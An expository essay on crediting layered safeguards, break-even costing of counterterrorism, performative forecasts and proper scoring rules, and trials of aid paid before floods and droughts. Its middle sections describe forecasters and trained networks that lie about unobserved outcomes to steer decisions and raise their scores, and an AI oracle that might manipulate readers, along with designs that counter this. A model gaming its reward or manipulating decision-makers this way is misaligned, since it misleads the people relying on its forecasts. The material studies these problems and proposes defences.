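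Collins suggested in 2000 that our answer depends on how far-fetched we find it that the ball could get past the wall, and Lewis adopts the idea. If we take seriously a ball that clears the wall or smashes through it, the catch made a difference and the fielder gets credit; otherwise he gets none. Lewis thinks ordinary language permits both answers. He treats a case of Ned Hall's in the same way. Billy, a fighter pilot, shoots down an enemy plane that is about to attack a bomber, and a second escort, Hillary, would have shot it down if he had missed. Hall credits Billy, arguing that adding an idle backup can't take away what he did. Billy seems to deserve more credit than the fielder, perhaps because it is easier to imagine a pilot missing than a ball going through a thick wall.

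In *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Hitchcock (2007) suspects that such judgements rest on several conflicting considerations rather than a single coherent concept. If he is right, an organisation with layered safeguards should first decide what it wants the credit for.

Suppose doctors in a hospital write 1,000 dangerous prescriptions. A pharmacist stops 900 of them, and a nurse at the bedside stops 90 of the remaining 100, so ten reach patients.

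| | Pharmacist | Nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Errors this person stopped | 900 | 90 |
| Extra errors that would reach patients without this person | 90 | 90 |

If we credit each catch to the person who made it, we get the first row, where the pharmacist looks ten times as useful as the nurse. A manager short of money might therefore drop the nurse's check. Errors reaching patients would then rise from 10 to 100, the same as if he had dropped the pharmacist's check.

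Someone who denies the fielder any credit would count only the errors that one person alone kept from patients, which is the second row. That row is the right one for deciding whether to drop one check, but it adds up to only 180, while the two checks together stopped 990 errors. This count credits nobody with the other 810, because either person would have stopped them alone. A manager who dropped both checks, expecting 180 more errors to reach patients, would get 990 more.

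Here, Collins's question about how far-fetched it is to get past the wall has a numerical answer. The nurse misses one error in ten, so each catch by the pharmacist had a 10 per cent chance of averting harm. This assumes that the two miss errors independently. If both rely on the same faulty patient chart, the nurse may catch few of the errors that the pharmacist misses, so her check would prevent much less harm than her general skill suggests.

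### How many events an action would have to avert

No one would test airport security by leaving half of America's airports unguarded. When a trial is impossible, evaluators can use break-even analysis to calculate how many events an action would have to avert to justify its cost. This reverses the cost and loss rule, since the evaluator starts with the cost and works back to the number of averted events.

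Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, examined the roughly 75 billion dollars a year that the United States added to its domestic counterterrorism spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Dividing 75 billion by the loss from one attack gives the number of attacks the spending must avert each year to justify its cost. They assume that the spending halves the risk, so twice that many attacks would have to occur each year without it.

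| Size of attack | Loss per attack | Must avert, per year | Would have to occur without the measures, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | $500 million | 150 | 300 |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 15 | 30 |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station | $5 trillion | 0.015 | 0.03 |

The last two columns are easy to mix up. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), by the same two authors, says that the measures would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year costing 100 million dollars each. But with the 45 per cent risk reduction it assumes, 1,667 is the number of attacks that would have to be coming, and the measures would need to stop 750 of them.

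Mueller and Stewart conclude that the required numbers of averted attacks are implausibly high. They count 54 cases in the twelve years after 2001 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States, and few of the plots could have done 500 million dollars of damage. They find the FBI's counterterrorism work easier to justify. It cost about 3 billion dollars a year, and averting six attacks the size of the Boston bombing each year, or one like 11 September about every 60 years, would cover that cost.

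The count of 54 cannot include people the security measures deterred before they had a plan. Mueller and Stewart reply that there were also few plots in the months just after the 2001 attacks, before the new measures were in place. This is useful evidence because most of the spending came later, although the public was unusually watchful then. They also doubt that agencies foiled many large plots in secret, since police forces usually publicise their successes. A Washington Post reporter who asked officials for examples, even in general terms, received none.

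The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) estimates that, at 15 million dollars per life, the 72 billion dollars spent on counterterrorism in 2016 would have had to prevent some 4,800 deaths a year to justify the expense. It compares this with the roughly seven people a year killed by Islamist extremists since 2001. But those deaths occurred with the measures in place. A very effective programme and a useless one could both leave seven deaths a year, so the figure cannot show how many the spending prevented.

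Break-even analysis therefore leaves the number of averted events unknown. It helps most when the required number is absurdly high or trivially low, because then a rough guess is enough, and much less with rare catastrophes. The whole 75 billion would pay for itself if it averted one nuclear explosion at Grand Central every 67 years, but nobody can tell from a list of foiled amateur plots whether it does.

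A total can also hide large differences between its parts. Mueller and Stewart think that hardened cockpit doors are worth their cost, but that air marshals and full-body scanners, which together cost nearly as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work, reduce the risk by a negligible amount. However, testing each programme separately can count the same averted attack more than once. If the FBI, the border agency and the airport screeners could each have stopped the same bomber, all three may count his attack as averted, and each could pass its break-even test with an attack that the other two would have prevented.

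## Forecasts that change what they predict

A break-even calculation assumes that the threat is fixed before anyone estimates it. But publishing a forecast can change the threat. For instance, if a city announces which blocks it expects burglars to hit on Friday, residents may lock their doors. In such a case there may be no correct forecast, and even if there is one, a forecaster who knew it might not want to publish it.

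### From Morgenstern to a proof

According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. He thought this set forecasts of social events apart from forecasts of natural ones.

The sociologist Robert Merton made a similar point in 1936 about Marx's prediction of growing misery for workers. He suggested that socialist preaching had helped to spread the trade unions that slowed it. In 1948 he described the opposite case, which he named the self-fulfilling prophecy. His best-known example is a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is about to fail and all withdraw their money.

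Two papers in 1954 showed that a forecast can still come true after everyone has read it, provided the public's response is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied price forecasts. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the expected winner or towards the underdog.

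Suppose R(p) is the chance of the event once people have read the forecast p. A forecast is correct if R(p) = p, so on a graph of R(p) against p, correct forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal. The curve cannot be below the diagonal at p = 0, because no chance is less than zero, or above it at p = 1, because no chance is greater than one. If the curve is continuous, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one correct forecast exists.

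Suppose R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p in a town where people take more precautions the higher the forecast. If a forecaster ignores their response and publishes 80 per cent, the event happens only 32 per cent of the time. If she then publishes 32 per cent, people relax and the chance rises to 61 per cent. Publishing 61 per cent lowers it to 44 per cent. The error shrinks with each correction, and her forecasts approach 50 per cent, which is correct because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

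The theorem allows for more than one correct forecast, and a correct forecast may not be good for anybody. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Under the paper's assumption about how people respond to the forecast, 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each be correct if published. A newspaper that starts at 55 per cent and keeps correcting its forecast will drift down to 10, while one that starts at 65 will drift up to 90. Both end up with an accurate forecast, but the bank's customers would much prefer the first outcome because a run is far less likely.

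### How a trigger breaks the proof

Early action often depends on a trigger, which creates the kind of jump that the 1954 proof assumes does not occur. Suppose an event has an 80 per cent chance if people do nothing and a 10 per cent chance if they act, and they act only when the forecast is 50 per cent or higher. Any forecast below 50 per cent is then too low, and any forecast of 50 per cent or higher is too high, so no single number is correct.

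Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing the forecast at random. In this example she would publish a number just under 50 per cent four times in seven and exactly 50 per cent the other three times. Over 700 days, the record would on average look like this:

| Published forecast | Days | Chance of the event | Events |
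|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 50 per cent | 400 | 80 per cent | 320 |
| 50 per cent | 300 | 10 per cent | 30 |
| Both together | 700 | 50 per cent | 350 |

The forecasts and the outcomes both average 50 per cent. Perdomo's much more general result holds for any response to the forecast, however irregular, and comes with a practical method. The forecaster runs an algorithm that adjusts its model as outcomes come in and saves every version, then picks a saved version at random for each new forecast. The remaining error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

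But the forecast in the table is nearly useless. It stays at about 50 per cent every day, while the true chance is either 80 or 10 per cent. Its average squared error is 0.25, the same as forecasting 50 per cent every day without looking at any data. It passes Perdomo's tests because they are also continuous, so their results are almost the same for forecasts of 49.99 and 50 per cent. A resident could learn far more by seeing whether people were acting.

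Perdomo gives a worse case, in which the chance of the event is always one percentage point away from the forecast, on the side nearer 50 per cent. A forecaster who always published 0 or 100 per cent would be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time. The randomised forecast, though calibrated, stays near 50 per cent and has about the largest squared error possible. Calibration is a sensible minimum standard for a weather forecast, but it is a poor guide to the quality of a forecast that changes the chance of the event it predicts.

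### Stability and optimality

Perdomo and three colleagues had named two possible goals for such a forecaster in 2020. Let D(θ) be the data that arise once people have responded to a model θ, and let Risk(θ, D) be the model's average error on data D. A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit better the data that arise under it:

θ_PS minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over all θ

A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error on the data that would arise under that other model:

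θ_PO minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

A forecaster looking for a stable model compares models on the same fixed data, while one looking for an optimal model also accounts for how each model would change the data. Ordinary weather forecasts don't affect the data, so the two goals are the same for them.

They can come apart sharply when a forecast is partly self-fulfilling. Suppose the chance of the event is 0.2 + 0.6p:

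| Published forecast | Chance that results | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 20 per cent | 0.20 |
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 0.25 |
| 100 per cent | 80 per cent | 0.20 |

The stable forecast is 50 per cent. A forecaster who publishes it and checks the results will find no reason to change it. But she could reduce her error by publishing 0 or 100 per cent, because an extreme forecast makes the event easier to predict, even though either forecast would be wrong by 20 points. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or fitting the world as it is, from steering, or pushing the world towards a state that is easier to fit. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since the forecaster never sees data that contradict it.

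Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that neither stability nor optimality implies the other, and that optimality is much harder to check. To confirm that a model is stable, its owner only has to put it into use and check whether another model would fit the new data better. To confirm that it is optimal, she would have to know how people would have responded to every model she did not use. She cannot observe those responses, so Holland's fundamental problem applies again, this time to a whole population instead of a city block.

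The difference matters when somebody pays or trains a forecaster for accuracy. A scoring rule scores a forecast by comparing it with what happened. The usual example is the Brier score, which is minus the squared error. It is "proper", meaning that a forecaster who cannot influence the event gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that this guarantee fails for performative forecasts. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once it is published. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one forecast is honest and a dishonest one scores better, and under fairly mild assumptions this is the normal case. Even a weak influence is enough. If publishing a forecast p makes the chance of the event 0.7 + 0.2p, the honest forecast is 87.5 per cent, but the forecaster gets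 the best expected Brier score by announcing 100 per cent, which makes the chance 90 per cent.

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to an honest one as they like. No scoring rule can do this for events with three or more possible outcomes. Even for yes-or-no events, the rules are hardly practical, because the reward for accuracy varies enormously with the probability. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. A better remedy is to train the forecaster differently. If each round of training treats the latest outcomes as fixed and only fits the forecaster to them, the forecaster gets no credit for influencing outcomes and tends to settle on a stable forecast.

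Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, object to the aim of finding forecasts that stay true after publication. They note that when officials use forecasts to decide who gets help, we usually want a forecast of high risk to prompt help that prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose an employment office predicts that a worker will be jobless for a long time and therefore gives the place on a training course to someone with better prospects. The worker stays jobless, and the forecast counts as a success. If the office had instead withheld the course because it wrongly predicted a low risk, the bad result would at least have revealed the error. In Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most from them.

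Their objection seems right for early action. The employment office needs to know how the worker would fare with and without the course. It doesn't need a number that will match next year's records.

### One forecast for each decision

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each decision. No single number was correct in the trigger example, but the forecaster could publish "80 per cent without action, 10 per cent with it". Both numbers stay correct however people respond. Climate scientists similarly publish expected temperatures for several scenarios of future emissions.

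*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist under two conditions. The forecast must affect the event only through the decision it is conditional on, and no hidden factor may influence both the decision and the event. If we know only which factors can influence which, both conditions are also necessary for that certainty. A burglary forecast that is conditional only on patrols could fail the first condition, because residents who read it may also buy better locks. The city would then have to make the forecast conditional on locks as well.

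People see the outcome of only one branch of a conditional forecast, as with Holland's two potential outcomes. Boeken and colleagues therefore separate observational correctness, which covers the decisions people might take after reading the forecast, from counterfactual correctness, which covers the rest. The counterfactual number matters most for judging early action, because a town that always acts will think its precautions nearly useless if it believes the chance of the event without action is 15 per cent when the true figure is 80.

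### Why a forecaster might lie about the other branch

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example from intensive care. Patients of a certain type have a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. A forecaster reports both probabilities, the hospital decides whether to give the extra care, and the forecaster gets a Brier score for the option the hospital chose.

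If the forecaster is honest, the hospital gives the extra care, and her expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. She could instead report that patients would die 90 per cent of the time without extra care and 95 per cent of the time with it. The hospital would then withhold the care, the patients would die about as often as she predicted, and her expected error would fall to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Her only false number is the death rate with extra care, which nobody could check because no patient received that care.

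Boeken and colleagues prove that no useful scoring rule of the ordinary kind can guarantee honesty if we know nothing about how decisions depend on forecasts, even when the probability on each branch is fixed. For example, decision-makers might happen to pick the less predictable option whenever the forecast is honest. The forecaster could then gain by misreporting the probabilities on both the observed and the unobserved branch.

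The same paper offers two solutions. In the first, the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best according to the forecast, and pays the forecaster according to how well things turn out, for example by the number of patients who survive. Talking the hospital out of useful care would then cost the forecaster money. The forecaster could still be careless with the numbers, since reporting 30 per cent instead of 20 would lead to the same decision, so Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy about the option actually chosen. The bonus has to be smaller than the gap in value between any two options, or the forecaster could gain by lying to earn it. The hospital must also put a number on everything it wants, which Hudson thinks is often difficult.

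The other way out is to remove the part of the score that depends on how predictable the event is. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error splits in two:

(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster is responsible for the first term. The second, unavoidable uncertainty, is why she prefers predictable branches. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate the first term alone from several outcomes under the same forecast. An honest forecaster then has an expected penalty of zero whichever option the hospital chooses, so she no longer gains by steering the choice. But her expected penalty is also zero if she lies about the extra care and is accurate about patients who go without it, so the method gives her no reason to get the unobserved branch right.

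Hudson's solution gives her such a reason by making two forecasters compete. Each gets her own score minus her rival's. Moving the hospital to a more predictable option would help both equally, so neither gains from it. For each option, the hospital uses the more favourable forecast. If one forecaster falsely reports a 95 per cent death rate with extra care, the other can honestly report 20 per cent. The hospital will then provide the care, and the honest forecaster will beat her rival by 0.56 on average. Hudson proves that the hospital picks the best option in every equilibrium, and that among scoring rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve that.

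Hudson also trained small neural networks in a simulated world with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Some networks were rewarded only for accuracy, and their training took into account how their predictions influenced the decision. These networks became better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action and worse at predicting the outcomes of all the others. The benefit to the simulated user levelled off early. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions kept improving and the user did better.

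The main proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Competition can penalize a forecaster for hiding what she knows, but it can't give the forecasters information they both lack. If the hospital has given extra care to every such patient for twenty years, both forecasters may have learned from the same one-sided records and agree on a wrong number.

### Making the other branch visible

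People can get evidence about an option they would normally reject only if somebody occasionally chooses it. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) reached this conclusion in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* by studying markets in which experts bet on the results of each possible decision. For example, a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time, and the market puts developer A at 60 per cent and developer B at 80. An expert who believes that A's figure should be 70 earns nothing by saying so, because the manager will hire B and cancel all bets on A. But the expert can profit by also reporting a falsely low figure for B, so that the manager hires A and the bet that moved A from 60 to 70 stands.

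Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that such a market can make honesty the single best policy for an expert's individual forecast if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The manager must decide partly by lottery and divide each score by the probability that the chosen option had of being picked. If B had a 95 per cent chance and A a 5 per cent chance, the manager would multiply scores for A by 20 and scores for B by about 1.05. An expert's expected score then no longer depends on who gets the job, so the expert gains nothing by trying to influence the choice.

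The lottery allows some events that action would have prevented. In the town example, the event has an 80 per cent chance of happening if nobody acts and a 10 per cent chance if people do. If the town leaves a random 5 per cent of 1,000 cases without action, about 40 events will occur in those 50 cases instead of 5. The town can then estimate the chance without action to within about 11 percentage points either way. Leaving out only 1 per cent would cause about 7 extra events rather than 35, but the margin would grow to about 25 points. The payments would also grow, because the town would have to multiply scores for inaction by 100. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that the sum a decision-maker might have to pay has no upper limit as the probability of choosing an option approaches zero.

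Hudson adds that people often cannot credibly promise to do something terrible because a lottery selected it. With competing forecasters, the lottery can leave out options that nobody would accept and still reward honesty about the rest. Other designs avoid the lottery. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) asks a single expert only to recommend an action, and *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) scores experts on things that people can observe whichever option they choose. Both can lead to good decisions, but a recommendation doesn't reveal how likely the event was without action, and a proxy reveals this only to the extent that it is related to the event.

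Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, leave the decision alone and randomise who gets to see the forecast. They were thinking of a very capable AI system that only answers questions, which they call an oracle, and they worried that it might choose its answers to manipulate the people reading them. In their design, a random device occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases people shut the oracle down with no reward before they read the answer. The reward is

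R = I_E · S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and I_E is 1 if the device hid the answer and 0 if it did not. Since only hidden answers count, the oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads its answer. It gains nothing by influencing readers, because it earns no reward when it has any.

In the trigger example, the best answer is 80 per cent, assuming that people act only if they see a forecast. On most days people read the forecast and act. The event then happens only 10 per cent of the time, so the forecast looks badly wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke show the same pattern in a small experiment. They trained a network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose profits rose when investors read a forecast. A company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 after a published forecast of 6.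 The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but never on published ones.

This kind of error is welcome when a forecast warns of harm. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to become self-negating. An oracle that estimates the danger if no warning were given helps them decide whether to act, and the cases in which its answers are hidden show whether its estimates are right.

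The design still has gaps. People may act even if nobody reads the forecast. If a town also hears warnings from a neighbouring weather service, the hidden cases will show the chance of the event with those other warnings in place. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke caution against asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. The hidden cases also provide no evidence about what happens when people read the forecast and act, so the town would have to estimate that from its ordinary records. Hiding a correct warning can hurt people, just as withholding an action by lottery can.

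*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which the forecast is hidden only in the oracle's planning model, so nobody has to go without a real warning. But the forecast is only as good as the oracle's model of a world in which nobody reads it, and there are no actually hidden forecasts to check that model against.

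## Field studies of aid sent before floods and droughts

Pople, Hill and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Importance of Being Early* that they could not randomise who received cash during the 2020 floods in Bangladesh, because refusing support to vulnerable people in a crisis conflicts with humanitarian principles. They point out that an experiment could vary the timing of aid instead. The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) did this in Nepal in 2022 and in Bangladesh in 2024. In each country, every household in the trial received the same sum, and a lottery decided only when it arrived.

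### Early cash against later cash

Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) report the results from both countries in *Fast Action for Floods*. WFP had registered poor households in flood-prone villages beforehand, and the lottery assigned whole villages to a payment date.

| | Nepal, 2022 | Bangladesh, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Villages | 68 early, 70 late | 100 early, 100 late, 100 last |
| Cash per household | $115, or 80% of a month's minimum food spending | $41, or 39% |
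| Flood peak | 9 October | 6 July |
| Early payments began | 11 October | 4 July |
| Later payments | Late November | Early August (late group), 6 September (last group) |
| Surveys | November, January, May | July, August, September |

WFP had meant to pay the early group in Nepal before the flood peaked, but the forecast reached the trigger during Dashain, the country's biggest Hindu festival, when banks were closed. *Impact evaluation of Anticipatory Action in Nepal* (Dunsch, Adusumalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that only half of the early households had their money by 14 October. The Nepal trial therefore compares cash that came days after a flood with cash that came about six weeks after it. Only the Bangladesh trial tested cash sent before the peak, and that cash was sent just two days ahead.

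The first survey took place before the late groups received their payments. Its main measure was a food consumption score, which counts how often a household ate various kinds of food in the past week and gives more weight to nutritious ones. Across the two countries, households paid early scored 1.1 points higher, or 2.4 per cent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6 per cent of the time. Most of the gain came from Nepal, where the difference was 2.9 points. In Bangladesh, where the payment was about a third as large, the difference was 0.5 points and could easily have been due to chance.

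Other results were firmer. Households that received aid early relied less on measures such as skipping meals or borrowing food, scoring 6.8 per cent lower on an index of such measures. They scored 0.101 standard deviations lower on a short questionnaire about anxiety and depression, and their life satisfaction was 0.179 standard deviations higher. In Bangladesh they also borrowed 9 dollars less and saved 3 dollars more.

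By the second survey, the late groups had their money too, and the differences in food and mental health had disappeared. In the third survey, early households in Bangladesh were skipping meals and resorting to similar measures slightly less, and across the two countries early households were eating slightly more meat. The survey found no difference between the early and late groups in overall food scores, mental health, wages or debts.

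Christian and colleagues regard the early gains as a pure benefit. The early and late groups were level at the second survey. If early cash had only moved the same benefit forward, the late groups should have been ahead, because they had been paid more recently. The early groups therefore seem to have lost nothing by being paid sooner. Results from Bangladesh support this argument. In August, the early group, paid six weeks before, had a food score 2.25 points higher than the last group, which was still waiting for its money.

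The argument is weaker for Nepal. Interviewers there reached the early group about four weeks after its payment but the late group about six weeks after, so they could have missed a short-lived boost. Late households had also spent 15 dollars more in the previous month on things other than food, mostly house repairs. Early households may have made their repairs sooner, but the first survey had no question about this. Humphrey and Kurtz, who reviewed the impact studies for the aid organisation Mercy Corps, think the overall gain in both countries may be "modest at best".

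Neither trial can show what is lost when a forecast is wrong, because the flood came in both countries. WFP had also chosen all the recipients before the flood, whereas an agency that waits can see whose homes are under water. About half of the households surveyed in Nepal said that water had entered their homes. For the same money, an agency could have waited and paid each of those families 230 dollars, which they might have preferred to 115 dollars in October. But 89 per cent of households said the flood had affected them in some way, so little of the early cash went to people it had spared.

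For the cost and loss rule, the trials help estimate how much more loss an early payment prevents than a later one when the flood comes. They do not show how often a flood follows the trigger.

### Early cash against no cash

Two studies of the 2020 floods in Bangladesh report more striking effects. Both compare families who received 4,500 taka, about two weeks' food spending, with families who received nothing.

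WFP had a contract with only one mobile money company, bKash, so it could not pay people on its lists whose bKash account was inactive or who used another company. Pople and colleagues used these people as their comparison group. The researchers phoned more than 9,000 households 10 to 12 weeks after the payments. Recipients' life satisfaction was 18.7 per cent higher, and their children were 3.8 per cent more likely to have eaten three meals the day before. In a later survey of some of the households, recipients were 52 per cent less likely to recall going a whole day without food during the flood.

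Active bKash accounts were not assigned at random, and people who have one may be better organised or better connected. But bKash was one of 16 similar services, and the two groups used phones and digital money to about the same extent, so the comparison seems reasonable. Five months after the payments, families that had not received the cash had caught up on children's meals and life satisfaction, though adults in recipient families still ate better.

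In *Effects of anticipatory humanitarian cash assistance to households*, Gros, Pronti and colleagues studied a smaller programme run by the Bangladesh Red Crescent. The programme had money for only some of the areas at risk, so some equally poor families received no cash. The researchers compared 222 recipients with 222 of these families, matched on characteristics such as household size, income and flood depth. Among recipients, 27 per cent had evacuated adults from the flooded area, compared with 11 per cent of the others. Recipients lost 9 per cent of their cows and calves, while the others lost 22 per cent. But recipients skipped meals and cut portions just as much as the others, and were more likely to report that someone in the household had been unable to work.

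Some of these results may be unreliable. Recipients rated their wellbeing at 3.6 out of 5, while non-recipients rated theirs at 2.3, a very large difference for 53 dollars paid seven months earlier. Red Crescent volunteers did the interviews, so recipients may have wanted to please the organisation that had paid them, and families it had passed over may have been annoyed. The researchers also matched households on food spending in the week before the interview. If the cash had affected that spending, the matching would have hidden part of its effect on food.

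But even a perfect comparison with families who got nothing measures the benefit of having the money at all as well as the benefit of having it early. If E, L and N are the average outcomes with early cash, late cash and no cash, then

E − N = (E − L) + (L − N)

In the 2024 trial, the early group's food score in August was 2.25 points above the unpaid group's, and the late group's was 1.08 points above it. The difference of 1.17 points, about half of the early group's gain, is the estimated effect of timing. This split is rough because only the 2.25-point gain is clearly different from zero. The first survey in each WFP trial also compared people who had received cash with people who had not yet received any, which helps to explain why nearly all the gains appeared in that survey.

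Advocates of early aid do not always distinguish between comparing it with no aid and comparing it with later aid. Center for Global Development's *Cash Before Calamity*, a blog post about the study by Pople and colleagues, calls anticipatory action "more effective than traditional responses", but acknowledges that the study did not compare early cash with cash paid after the flood. Pople and colleagues did find that, among recipients, adults ate slightly better for each extra day between the payment and the local flood peak. This supports paying sooner, although the analysis was exploratory.

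### Larger payments, droughts and hard winters

The IRC tested a much larger payment, 400 dollars, in northeast Nigeria. Burke, Balana and Clingain (2023), in *Acting before disaster strikes*, report that households randomly chosen to receive cash before a flood prepared more for it, invested more in productive assets and used fewer harmful ways of coping than households paid afterwards, about four months later. Humphrey and Kurtz note that early recipients did not eat significantly better or report higher wellbeing. These results are almost the reverse of those in Nepal, where early cash improved diets for a few weeks but did not change investment.

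According to Humphrey and Kurtz, families in Niger who received cash before a drought had better food security than families who received the usual later aid, but their livelihoods were no better protected. Crop pests and violence were also hurting the families.

A randomised study in western Mongolia by the German research institute RWI covered herders at risk of an extreme winter in 2020/21 and found no detectable effect in the full sample. Poorer herders with small herds did benefit, ending up with more livestock and food. That makes sense, since a family with few animals has less money for fodder and is closer to losing its livelihood. But a benefit found only in a subgroup is weaker evidence than one found across the full sample, and it would be good to see another trial confirm it.

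Humphrey and Kurtz suggest three conditions under which early cash protects livelihoods as well as feeding people sooner. The coming disaster must threaten severe losses, the payment must be large enough to prevent them, and people must have something useful to do with the money in time. The second condition has the best support. In a trial in Somalia, FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, randomly assigned households to receive either 210 dollars at once before a forecast drought or 70 dollars a month for three months. Both improved food security, but only the single payment, which made it easier to buy feed for a whole herd, significantly reduced livestock losses.

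The evidence for the other two conditions comes mostly from comparing countries. Nigeria and Nepal differed in payment size, length of delay, household type and the presence of armed conflict, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered. Severity is also partly a matter of judgement. Humphrey and Kurtz call the Nepal flood relatively moderate, but Dunsch and colleagues report that it killed at least 35 people and displaced about 3,000 families.

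The third condition is plausible, largely for reasons unrelated to aid. Many Somali herders knew about the forecasts before the 2021 drought but hesitated to sell animals or move. If they sold early and the rains improved, they would have given up part of the herd for nothing, and moving could take them into areas with fighting. Like an aid agency, they risked acting in vain, but they had far less money to absorb the loss.

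WFP (2025) brought together 16 studies of its own programmes in 12 countries and graded them by quality. Only two, in Nepal and Bangladesh, were randomised. In 12 of 15 study locations, recipients relied less on skipping meals and similar measures than comparison households did, but only three of these differences were statistically significant, and some of the others had not been tested. Recipients did worse in Haiti, Zimbabwe and Somalia.

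Most of the weaker studies of early aid compare people an agency chose to help with people it did not, so they could all be wrong in the same direction. This weakens WFP's argument that early aid probably works in general because weak and strong studies mostly point the same way. Some results are also hard to reconcile. In Zimbabwe, recipients harvested 27.6 kilograms per hectare, against 4.8 in the comparison group, yet they ate worse. In Somalia, recipients were more likely to have an acceptable diet but also relied more on skipping meals and similar measures. Differences between the groups before the aid arrived could explain both sets of results.

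### Seven dollars for every dollar

Aid agencies often claim much larger returns than these trials suggest. WFP's *Saving lives, time and money* (2025), a brochure written with FAO and OCHA, repeats the estimate of up to seven dollars gained for each dollar spent early, and gives a figure of about 35 dollars saved for floods in Nepal. For the 2023–2024 drought in southern Africa, it says a dollar provided beforehand had the same impact as 1.30 dollars provided later.

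The 35 dollars come from a model of what agencies would save on emergency response over 20 years, for example because fewer people would still need help, while the 1.30 comes from a comparison with later aid. The Nepal trial's result is much closer to the 1.30. By January, families with one early payment were doing about as well as families with one late payment of the same size. This suggests that an early dollar replaces about one late dollar and also gives families some weeks of better food.

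FAO's *Impact of Early Warning Early Action* (2018) reports a benefit-to-cost ratio of 7.1 for aid to herders in Mongolia. FAO expected a dzud there in the winter of 2017–18, a winter in which snow and ice keep animals from reaching pasture. In December it paid poor herding families for a sheep and a goat each, so that they would have cash and fewer animals to feed. From February it gave them fodder and supplements. In May it interviewed herders who had taken part and some who had not. FAO put the cost at 285 dollars per household and the benefit at 2,008 dollars.

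The value of animals saved made up 778 of the 2,008 dollars. This figure has some basis in measurement, because FAO compared survey data from families in the programme and families outside it. But FAO had chosen the neediest families, with small herds and little other support, so the families outside the programme may not show how the chosen ones would have fared without help. Extra milk and cashmere added about 120 dollars.

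The largest item, 1,110 dollars, was the loss in herd value that families supposedly avoided because their animals were in better condition. No family received this money, and families would gain it only by selling the animals, or borrowing against them, before thinner animals recovered on summer grass.

Participants' animals may not even have been in better condition than those of non-participants. FAO reports that 26 per cent of participants saw no deterioration in their animals, while 71 per cent of non-participants saw a decline. Because these percentages count opposite answers, up to 74 per cent of participants may also have seen a decline, about the same as among non-participants. Unless many of the remaining participants said that their animals had improved, the survey gives little support for the largest benefit in the calculation.

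| Benefits counted | Dollars per household | Return per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| Everything FAO included | 2,008 | 7.0 |
| Without the herd's higher value | 898 | 3.2 |
| Animals saved only | 778 | 2.7 |
| Animals saved only, if half of such warnings come true | 389 | 1.4 |

The last row is an illustration, and it is somewhat pessimistic because fodder is worth something even in a mild winter. But the 285 dollars cover only the work on the ground, not the cost of being ready. Judged on the animals alone, the programme still looks worthwhile if the comparison between the two groups is fair. A return of two or three dollars, though lower than seven, would be very good for most aid.

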